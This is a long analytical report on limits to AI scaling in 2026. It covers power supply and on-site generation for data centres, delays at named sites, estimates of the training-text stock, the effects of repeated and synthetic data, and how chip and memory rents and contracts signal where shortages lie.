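The November 2026 midterm elections added to this risk. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity face new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than six times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, so developers would probably have dropped much of it anyway. *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) finds that developers face a more fractured landscape than ever. This hurts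 anyone committed to one location, but a project blocked in one state may be welcome in another.

### Ways around the grid

Cost rarely stops a company from getting power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a private power plant for such a site would add about $5 billion, or 13%, to that cost. Even at the average US household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a gigawatt site all year would use only $1.4 billion of electricity.

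They also estimate that a gigawatt used to sell answers from a leading model can bring in $100 billion a year, enough at a 90% margin to pay for the power plant in 20 days. That is a best case, since many chips are used for research or for free users. But even a tenth of that revenue, at the same margin, would pay for the plant in under seven months. An AI company can therefore accept expensive and inefficient power if it comes sooner.

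Many AI data centres are turning to on-site gas generation. In 2024, xAI's first data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter. The number of manufacturers with large orders had risen from 12 to 22 in a year, and many of them make piston engines rather than turbines.

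However, only about 3 gigawatts of US computing will run on on-site power by the end of 2026. *US Grid Constraints*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), raised the possibility of more than 40 gigawatts by 2028, which would require growth of about 3.7-fold a year. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Part of the gap comes from spare capacity, since the IEA finds that a site relying on its own gas plants has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand. At that rate, 75 gigawatts of equipment would supply 44 to 58 gigawatts of demand, still about twice the IEA's figure or more. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, so it has an interest in making the market look large. But it also counts orders, whereas the IEA forecasts working plants, and some orders belong to projects that have already failed, whose turbines are starting to appear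 on a second-hand market.

The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is clearly faster, because turbines are in short supply. Turbines also need air permits, which can take a year or more even in the fastest states. For its second Memphis site, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. A federal court is now considering a challenge to that rule. Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico ran into permit and pipeline delays and switched to fuel cells, which pollute less.

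Data centres can also reduce their demands on the grid by using less power at peak times. Grid operators build for peaks that last a few hours a year, and half the time in 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity sat unused. A Duke University study described by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that about 100 gigawatts of new demand could connect in the United States without new power plants or lines, provided the new customers cut back when the grid is under the most strain. A data centre that shut down completely for 1% of the year would lose about 88 hours of computing, which is little compared with the benefit of opening years earlier.

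Texas already has arrangements like this. In two that regulators had approved by May 2026, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup power so that the power plant next to it can send its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction. Batteries could cover some of those hours and smooth out sudden swings in power demand from AI workloads. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

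Companies can also build abroad. The fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list is in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts of IT power. China has spare power, but export controls limit the chips it can get.

### What happened at named sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when four US sites would pass one gigawatt. The table also includes Abilene, where Epoch AI had expected the last two buildings in July 2026. Total power is IT power times Epoch AI's standard multipliers.

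| Site and chip owner | Expected to pass 1 GW | IT power, late 2026 | Total power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 471 MW | 0.6 GW |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

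Two of the five were still well short of a gigawatt late in the year. These figures are uncertain. Another version of the list has Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and Prometheus at 676, but Prometheus is below a gigawatt in both versions. New Carlisle was only about two months late. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, it passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times as much capacity as Abilene.

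Meta's Prometheus site is the clearest case of power holding back a site. Meta put many of its chips in large weatherproof tents, which are quick to build, and planned to run them on nearby gas plants. At the end of August 2026, Epoch AI found from infrared drone video that four of six tents in one group were running. Another twelve looked finished but were not yet connected to their power plants. More generation there would have immediately increased computing.

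The cause of Abilene's delays is less clear. According to building permits, the third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026, but they still weren't online in June. The site's 360 megawatts of gas turbines took 13 months to build and were ready in January. They could power more than two buildings even without the grid. This suggests that a turbine shortage didn't cause the delays, though the grid connection may have.

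Abilene also shows that satellite images can mislead, because a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not it has power. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were running there, because four buildings looked complete. A few days later, a post by Oracle implied that the true figure was half that, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it cut its estimate. Epoch AI now puts the site at its full 824 megawatts. That change came in the month to which it had postponed the last two buildings, so the new figure may partly reflect the schedule.

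The Shackelford site had no computing online in July. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that SynMax's satellite images showed only one of the site's buildings under construction and that the first building would probably be delayed into 2027. The companies involved denied any delay, and in September Holbrook and colleagues expected the site to start running very soon.

Broader counts show that delays were common before the current rush. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, according to Latitude Media. Goldman Sachs reports that about 28% of data centres due within a year have historically missed their date, so 2025 looks like an ordinary year. Sightline expected up to half of the projects due in 2026 to slip, and Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online. But Goldman Sachs finds that the most common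 causes of delay are supply chains and labour. A site with plenty of power can still lack electricians or switchgear, so a delay alone is weak evidence of a power shortage.

### From one site to the total

A local power shortage often moves computing elsewhere instead of reducing it. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but decided to put the extra capacity at other locations. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Someone tracking only OpenAI's plans for Abilene would have counted a loss of 0.9 gigawatts, although total capacity may well have grown.

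If power limited the world's total AI computing capacity, chips would pile up in warehouses. This wouldn't show up in Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch assumes an installation delay instead of measuring one.

The 2027 forecasts for chip supply and data centre power are closer than either side of the debate suggests. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take 86% of 3 nm wafers, which at late-2025 output would make about 23 gigawatts of Rubin chips worldwide. SynMax forecasts a little over 20 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States alone. New 3 nm lines would raise the chip figure, and some of the new data centres won't be for AI, so power could be the tighter limit in the United States while chips are the tighter limit elsewhere.

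Power would become a worldwide limit if the different ways of getting it ran short together. Gas plants, grid upgrades and new sites abroad all need electrical equipment and skilled workers, so a shortage of those would affect every site. But a company that can't get a turbine can order piston engines or fuel cells from dozens of competing manufacturers, whereas chipmakers can get EUV machines only from ASML.

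## Data stock estimates and training experiments

A developer with enough chips and power still needs training data. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, most of it written by people and copied from the web. People write new text far more slowly than AI companies add chips, so forecasters have tried to estimate when training runs will have used all the available text.

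### Counting the web

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They calculate

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token.

One estimate of the text on the web uses the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the number of web pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When the uncertainty in each number is included, the median is 510 trillion and the 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The range is wide mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

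Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But developers can train on that part several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. The two adjustments partly cancel out. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

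The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with the paper's median date of 2028 (80% range 2026 to 2032).

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that roughly half of good training data had to come from books, papers and similar sources. In later experiments, carefully filtered web text worked at least as well, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments also found that repeating text during training does little harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

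Since the revision, published training sets have grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4-fold a year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and on that trend the largest sets of 2026 would have about 86 trillion. Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This is weak evidence about the leading labs, which mostly keep their dataset sizes secret.

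Recent warnings repeat the 2024 estimate, so they add little to it. The Chinese newspaper article *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) cites the 2026–2032 range, and Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* reports that the 2026 AI Index does too.

Text is much scarcer in some languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, which would be under 7 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens before filtering. Chinese developers also train on English, so the shortage probably limits their models' knowledge of China more than the models' size.

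### How much text a run needs

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens therefore takes *C* = 6*ND* FLOP. If the best model for a given budget uses *k* tokens per parameter, then

*D* = √(*kC*/6).

The Chinchilla rule sets *k*, the number of training tokens per parameter, at 20. Under this rule, the training text needed grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times as much compute requires only 10 times as much text.

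*AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With that much compute, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have 2.9 trillion parameters and need about 58 trillion training tokens (√(20 × 10²⁷ ÷ 6)).

Mixture-of-experts models need more training text than dense models. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the AI forecaster Vladimir Nesov therefore argues that forecasts based on 20 tokens per parameter overestimate how long the data will last. He relies on the scaling experiments in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). In those experiments, a model that uses one in eight of its experts for each token does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 does best with about six times as many. Nesov also starts from 40 tokens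 per parameter instead of 20, because Meta found that ratio was best for its largest Llama 3 model.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4×10²⁷ FLOP | 5×10²⁸ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 58 trillion | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 82 trillion | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| One in 8 experts active | 120 | 140 trillion | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
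| One in 32 experts active | 240 | 200 trillion | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

At a fixed compute budget, a mixture-of-experts model needs more training tokens when a smaller share of its experts is active. The arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, but the text has to train all the parameters. With one in 32 experts active, each expert sees about a thirty-second of the tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) supports this with separate experiments, in which activating a smaller share of the experts lowered the best number of active parameters at every budget. Since compute is six times active parameters times tokens, fewer active parameters mean more tokens for the same compute.

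A dense model trained at the Chinchilla ratio would use up 300 trillion tokens in a run of about 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP. The model in the last row would do so at about 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a twelfth as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the model in the last row would reach that point about a year and a half sooner. Nesov's higher starting ratio accounts for a factor of two in the gap. The mixture-of-experts design accounts for the remaining factor of six, or a little over a year.

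Real models use even more text per active parameter than Nesov's ratios imply. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro, 49 billion of them active, so its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 670 per active parameter. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, or about 1,300 tokens for each. Developers do this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At V4-Pro's ratio, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 330 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole effective stock.

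A developer that is short of text can use more of the model's experts for each token or make the model larger, though this reduces efficiency somewhat in training and more in inference. The table therefore gives the amount of text that makes best use of the compute, but a run can go ahead with less.

### Training on the same text again

The standard experiment on repeated data is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model finished with only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text *U* tokens are worth after *R* extra passes:

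effective tokens = *U* + 15*U*(1 − e^(−*R*/15)).

Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 180 trillion fresh tokens, close to the 200 trillion in the table's last row. Repeating text can make it equivalent to at most 16 times as much fresh text. Adding Python code to the text also helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, find that the older formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared each repeated run with one pass over the same text and with fresh text at the same compute. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text, a result the formula can't produce. On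 a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

The penalty for repeating text grew roughly in proportion to

(passes − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens.

This matters a great deal for mixture-of-experts models, because Chai and Xiong's formula counts all parameters, and every parameter is active in their dense models. For the 10²⁷ FLOP run with one in 32 experts active, repeating 40 trillion tokens five times would add about 40 times as much extra loss if total parameters count as it would if only active ones do. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of total and active parameters at scale.

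Chai and Xiong also find that a fixed body of text limits how large a model is worth training. With a billion tokens, the best model had 297 million parameters and made 5.6 passes over the text, after which any extra compute made its predictions worse. If the best model size grew in proportion to the text, 40 trillion tokens would support a run of about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP. This is a rough upper guess, because it extrapolates to 40,000 times as much text and the best size grew slightly more slowly than the text did.

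One commenter on Nesov's post objected that very large datasets already repeat themselves. Twenty differently worded explanations of the same equation may teach little more than the first ten, so a second pass over 40 trillion tokens might be worth less than a second pass over 40 billion. Another commenter answered that many rare things appear only once in every hundred billion tokens, and that more text keeps helping with those. Researchers could test this by repeating datasets of different sizes, but the runs would be expensive.

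### Text that models write

Models could generate their own training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The danger is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the last one's output and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. This happens because a model tends to underrepresent rare patterns in its output, so the next model has even fewer examples of them to train on.

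Mixing in real text limits the damage. Suppose each model writes about rare subjects 10% less often than its training text did. After ten generations that train only on the previous model's output, rare subjects appear 35% as often as they originally did. If half of every generation's training text is real, their frequency in the training text settles at 91% of the original level. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which such mixtures, or more varied data, reduced the problem. They call the overall evidence on synthetic text mixed, with the clearest successes in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output.

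Good synthetic text also takes a lot of compute to generate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a model could write text as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute if it reasoned step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer. Suppose such a model writes the training text for a model with *N* parameters and ten times its training compute. The smaller model has about *N*/3.2 parameters, and generating a token takes two operations per parameter. Generating *D* tokens with this reasoning therefore takes 10 × 2 × (*N*/3.2) × *D*, or about 6.3*ND*, operations, compared with 6*ND* for the training itself. Synthetic text would roughly double the total compute needed. The number of chips needed would rise even more, because memory bandwidth limits text generation.

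When Epoch AI made its estimate, nobody had shown that synthetic data works for pre-training a frontier model. DeepSeek removed mass-produced, machine-written pages from the web data for its V4 models, so at least one leading developer considers uncontrolled synthetic text harmful.

### Pictures, video and private text

Images and video are plentiful, but the number of text tokens they equal depends on an arbitrary conversion rate. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is about 440 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the web's text. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, which would raise the total for the images alone to 10 quadrillion tokens without adding any information. This is partly why Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of all the data available by 2030 ranged so widely, from 400 trillion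 to 20 quadrillion tokens.

It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects companies to train on much more video in the near term but doubts they will keep increasing the amount. In 2025, models were still worse with images than with text.

Private text is a large reserve that companies mostly can't use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Datasets grow so fast that using all of this text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Doing so would also gravely violate users' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the text.

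Some companies are instead buying used books, in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026). If a book has 100,000 words, a million different ones hold about 0.13 trillion tokens, less than 1% of V4-Pro's training text, so the buyers must want the books for their quality. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) finds that owners of online text are attaching more conditions to its use.

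### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, started with tens of millions of tokens of problems and answers and generated trillions of tokens in its attempts to solve them. The scarce input is hard, useful tasks whose answers can be checked, such as programming problems with tests.

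Training tasks also become less useful as a model improves. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, all its attempts get the same score and the training has nothing to reinforce. *RLVE* (2025) reports that a fixed set of problems stops being informative once the model has mastered the hardest ones, and that learning is slow when most of the problems are too easy or too hard. Because collecting more problems with known answers is expensive, *RLVE* uses programs that generate unlimited problems, check the answers and raise the difficulty as the model improves. It started with a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning on a large and varied set of problems, and better tasks helped that model more than additional chips would have.

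This works best for puzzles, mathematics and code. A program can't easily generate a realistic legal dispute and check the advice, so companies pay experts. According to 姚, revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells specialist training data, rose 18-fold in a year, and investors now value the company at over $3.5 billion. Its methods reduce the amount of data experts must label by hand. For a model that sorts cancer patients' records, specialists wrote eight rules for labelling the records automatically and checked the results against 3,200 that experts had labelled by hand.

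*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) generalises the point, arguing that text is easy to generate but the world is running out of independent checks on whether it is true. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba and propose commercial platforms as a source of such checks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But it fits the evidence that synthetic data works best where checking is easy.

The effect of extra compute is harder to pin down. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes each run by the performance at which it would level off and how efficiently it gets there. Its experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on checkable mathematics problems for up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and it fitted a curve to the first half of the training to predict the rest. A curve with a ceiling means that more compute eventually stops helping unless something else changes,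 such as the tasks or the method. But even 20,000 H100-hours at peak 16-bit speed come to only about 7×10²² FLOP, roughly 14,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra's total, so an extrapolation across one doubling is weak evidence about training at that scale.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model learned in pre-training, a shortage of text would eventually limit it too. Nesov thought in 2025 that this was a serious possibility. His main evidence is a test that gives a model *k* attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With few attempts, models did better after reinforcement learning. The same models without it took the lead once the number of attempts reached a point between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark. More training didn't raise that number, which suggests that the training made models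 more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. In another experiment, training on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning made a model comparable in ability to models trained with reinforcement learning.

AlphaZero is evidence for the opposing view because it learned to play board games at a superhuman level entirely from its own games. Nesov accepted that larger runs might also create abilities in language models, but said that no one had publicly shown this. The early 2025 test he cites covers small models and short problems, so it can't establish a limit for the much larger runs since then.

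The distinction also matters less for long tasks, where training that only makes single steps more reliable can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the task in about 1% of attempts, so it almost certainly succeeds at least once in 400. If training raises each step to 98%, the model succeeds on its first attempt 67% of the time. On a task with 100 such steps, the original model would practically never succeed, even in 400 attempts, while the trained one would succeed in 13% of attempts.

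### How data differs from chips and power

Any number of companies can train on the same web page, whereas each stack of memory goes into only one accelerator. The supply of public text therefore limits the useful size of a single training run, but not the number of runs or the world's total computing. Private data and expert-written tasks are different because their owners can sell them to one company and refuse another.

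Producing more data also does not require waiting for a factory to be built. A company that needs more tasks can hire experts now, though the best ones are scarce. Paying people to write ordinary text would not work at the scale of frontier training. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

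A training run can't start without chips or electricity, but it can proceed with too little text, though the model will learn less per FLOP. Epoch AI's simple model of this effect fixes the text at 300 trillion tokens while developers keep training larger language models. The gains level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold more compute. For most of that range, text and compute would each partly limit the result, like memory and sites in the earlier example with lean chips.

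Most ways around a text shortage also use more hardware. Synthetic text and reinforcement learning both need chips to generate trillions of tokens, so a shortage of human text would increase demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

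## Prices, contracts and company statements

If developers are short of hardware, they should be bidding up its price. The input that limits scaling should get more expensive, and its sellers should be able to demand long contracts. Buyers should also be willing to pay for the sellers' new factories, since an extra unit is worth more to them than it costs to make. An input with slack should show none of these signs. Prices are more up to date than component counts, but they are easy to misread.

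### What the rent on an old chip shows

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building and staff, and that it rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Each new generation of Nvidia chips does three or four times as much work for at most twice the price. If customers could buy as many new chips as they wanted, he says, an H100 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

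By March 2026, some AI labs had signed contracts to rent H100s for two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud company it knew for a modest cluster that month and found that other customers had taken everything. Patel argues that when new chips are scarce, the rent on an old one depends on the value of what it can produce. That value has risen because models have improved. An H100 can generate more and better tokens an hour with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4.

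A rented H100 comes with a building and electricity, so a shortage of either chips or power would raise its rent. But an operator short of power would want to replace old chips, because chips two years newer do about twice as much work per watt. Owners who rent out H100s for another two or three years are giving up that chance, which suggests new chips were harder to get than power. This is only moderate evidence, because many older buildings lack the liquid cooling the newest racks need.

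Other signs help to tell the possible limits apart.

| What is short | Rent for running chips | Chips not yet installed | Orders for memory and wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Rises | Sell out | Rise |
| Power or buildings | Rises | Pile up | Fall later |
| Money | Falls | Pile up | Buyers cancel them |

### Rents in late 2026

GPU rents rose a lot after March, and some fell in November. The table uses figures from three firms that track these rents, as reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) and Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

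| Firm | Chip | Period | Change in rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon Data | B200, no long contract | May to November | +28% |
| Silicon Data | B200, 12-month contract | May to November | +22% |
| Silicon Data | B200, 24-month contract | May to November | +14% |
| Ornn | B200 | Three months to early December | +40%, to $8.92 |
| SemiAnalysis | B200 | Three months to early December | +20%, to $6.62 |
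| Ornn | B200 | Early to late November | −9% |
| Ornn | H200 | Early to late November | −16% |
| Ornn | B300 | Mid-October to late November | −24% |
| SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300 contracts | November | −10% |

Ornn's latest figure for the B200 is 35% higher than SemiAnalysis' figure for the same chip, so a 10% fall is weak evidence of a turning point. The falls also started from a very high level. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres and develops the Grok models. SpaceX is now offering them at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. That is still more than twice the highest rent Patel reported in March for the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed but less memory.

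Silicon Data's figures suggest that buyers expect the shortage to ease. If all three kinds of B200 rental cost the same in May, a 24-month contract signed in November costs an average of 14% more than the May price over its two years. The first year is worth 22% more than the May price, so the second is worth only 6% more. Some of the drop between the two years is normal, because the chip will be a year older.

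Chip rents can fall because supply has grown, in which case trading rises, or because customers have dropped out, in which case it falls. According to 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to supply and says trading rose. For most of 2026, the large labs and cloud companies had reserved nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, partly because they could borrow more easily, leaving few for shorter contracts. Now an Nvidia programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting.

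Together these come to about 3% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. They can still move the price because little of the rest is for rent. Patel says that contracts of more than three years cover over 98% of the computing capacity at CoreWeave, a large chip rental company. SpaceX also plans to offer short contracts at sites where it is building 3 gigawatts of capacity. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Owners who expect this increase have good reason to sign tenants now, even at a discount.

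Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks but falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need fast links. He owns large clusters, so he benefits if people believe this. But he also wants to rent chips for Grok so that Colossus 2 can be used only for training, and tenants don't normally try to push rents up. He will only consider GB300s that are already running. Customers who can wait until February 2027 can reserve 20,000 of them now.

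There is some evidence that customers are dropping out too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said startups had committed to more servers than they could use. But Сизов quotes managers at Ornn and Silicon Data who see no general fall in demand. Silicon Data has a reason to play down weak demand, because its sister company brokers computing power, but its index does show rents well above May's.

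### Who pays for the expansion

Memory passes the price test, though HBM's own price is a poor guide to scarcity because memory makers agree it in advance, while ordinary DRAM prices can move quickly. Ordinary DRAM had caught up with HBM in profitability by early 2026. That doesn't necessarily mean HBM had become less scarce, because both are made from the same wafers and HBM needs three to four times as many per gigabyte.

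At an illustrative HBM price of $12 per gigabyte, a memory maker would earn more per wafer from ordinary DRAM once DRAM sold for more than about $4 per gigabyte, or about $3 with HBM4, ignoring the cost of stacking. If DRAM rose to $6, HBM would have to sell for $18 to $24 to earn as much per wafer. A B300 with 288 GB would then cost $1,700 to $3,500 more to make, which its owner could recover by renting it out for 11 to 22 days at SemiAnalysis' rate for the older B200. AI companies can therefore outbid almost anyone for memory. SemiAnalysis expected that they would have to pay more than their existing contract prices to get more HBM, and that this would show in the negotiations for 2027.

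Prices of finished goods were still rising in November, when *There Is No End In Sight For The GPU Supply Problem* (Hively, 2026) linked soaring graphics card prices to the tight supply of DRAM. Memory also passes the other two tests. SK Hynix's long contracts require deposits, and customers have reportedly offered to fund its production lines. An offer is a weaker commitment than a deposit, but buyers rarely offer to pay for a supplier's factory when they can get the product elsewhere.

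Logic wafers are scarce, but their price doesn't reveal the shortage. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, to 66.4%, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). TSMC blamed the start-up of its 2 nm lines and the cost of its overseas factories. It could easily have covered both by charging whatever the market would bear. Instead, it decides which customers get wafers, so a shortage shows up as refused orders.

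Patel says a large part of Google's $180 billion capital budget for 2026 goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Buyers don't usually pay deposits that early for something they expect to find easily, so the deposits are some evidence that Google expects power to be in short supply by then.

For accelerators, some financial support goes from seller to buyer. Nvidia has promised guarantees of up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, describes another arrangement in which Nvidia takes a share of its customers' revenue, and the first two partners could deploy up to 210,000 chips. Nvidia wouldn't need to offer this support if all its customers had enough money. It may also want to keep small cloud companies in business so that it depends less on Google and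 Amazon, which design their own chips.

Nvidia's guarantees came under scrutiny after a leadership upheaval in the autumn. Nandlall (2026), in *Nvidia, post-Huang*, expects any slowdown in these guarantees to shift computing towards the largest cloud companies. The same chips would then go to different buyers, so the world's total computing would not necessarily fall.

### Microsoft, TSMC and what each can see

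In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC, by contrast, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. The article adds that the company looks at its customers' finances, construction and power supply when it plans capacity, and has sent a team to the United States to check on power and data centres.

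Both statements can be true. Nadella was describing one company's sites, and a company whose chips arrive before its buildings are ready has a local shortage of power even if the world is short of chips. Patel described a similar problem in March, when data centre delays meant that CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and others sometimes sold less computing than they had promised. The two statements were also made almost a year apart, and in that time AI chips moved to TSMC's crowded 3 nm lines.

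TSMC sells wafers, so it gains when customers fear a shortage. Nadella was speaking when investors were worried about a glut of computing, and a lack of power is a more comfortable explanation for idle chips than a lack of demand. TSMC's claim deserves more weight, mainly because the company is acting on it and would be left with empty factories if demand disappeared. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and significantly more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years.

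The forecast for 2027 is less firm than the headline. According to Yicai, TSMC's C.C. Wei said on the same call that customers were still raising their requests and that he couldn't judge whether the gap would widen or narrow.

TSMC has good reason to check its customers' power and finances instead of trusting their orders, because orders can rise during a shortage even when nobody needs more chips. Suppose buyers together need 100 chips a quarter, factories can make 80, and sellers divide them in proportion to orders. Buyers who receive 80% of their orders will order 125 next time to get 100. Sellers can then fill only 64% of the orders, so buyers order 156. Orders grow 25% a quarter and reach 244 after four rounds. If factories then raise output to 105, every buyer gets enough, and orders drop back to 100 or lower.

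In this example, orders fall by 59% although use never falls. After three rounds, orders are 2.4 times supply, so SK Hynix's report that customers want more than twice what it can make is compatible with a real shortage of only 20%. Deposits discourage such over-ordering, and real buyers would probably notice it before the fourth round, but the mechanism explains why a shortage can seem to end suddenly. The startups renting out spare servers fit this pattern, and in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) warns that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment.

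### When money is the limit

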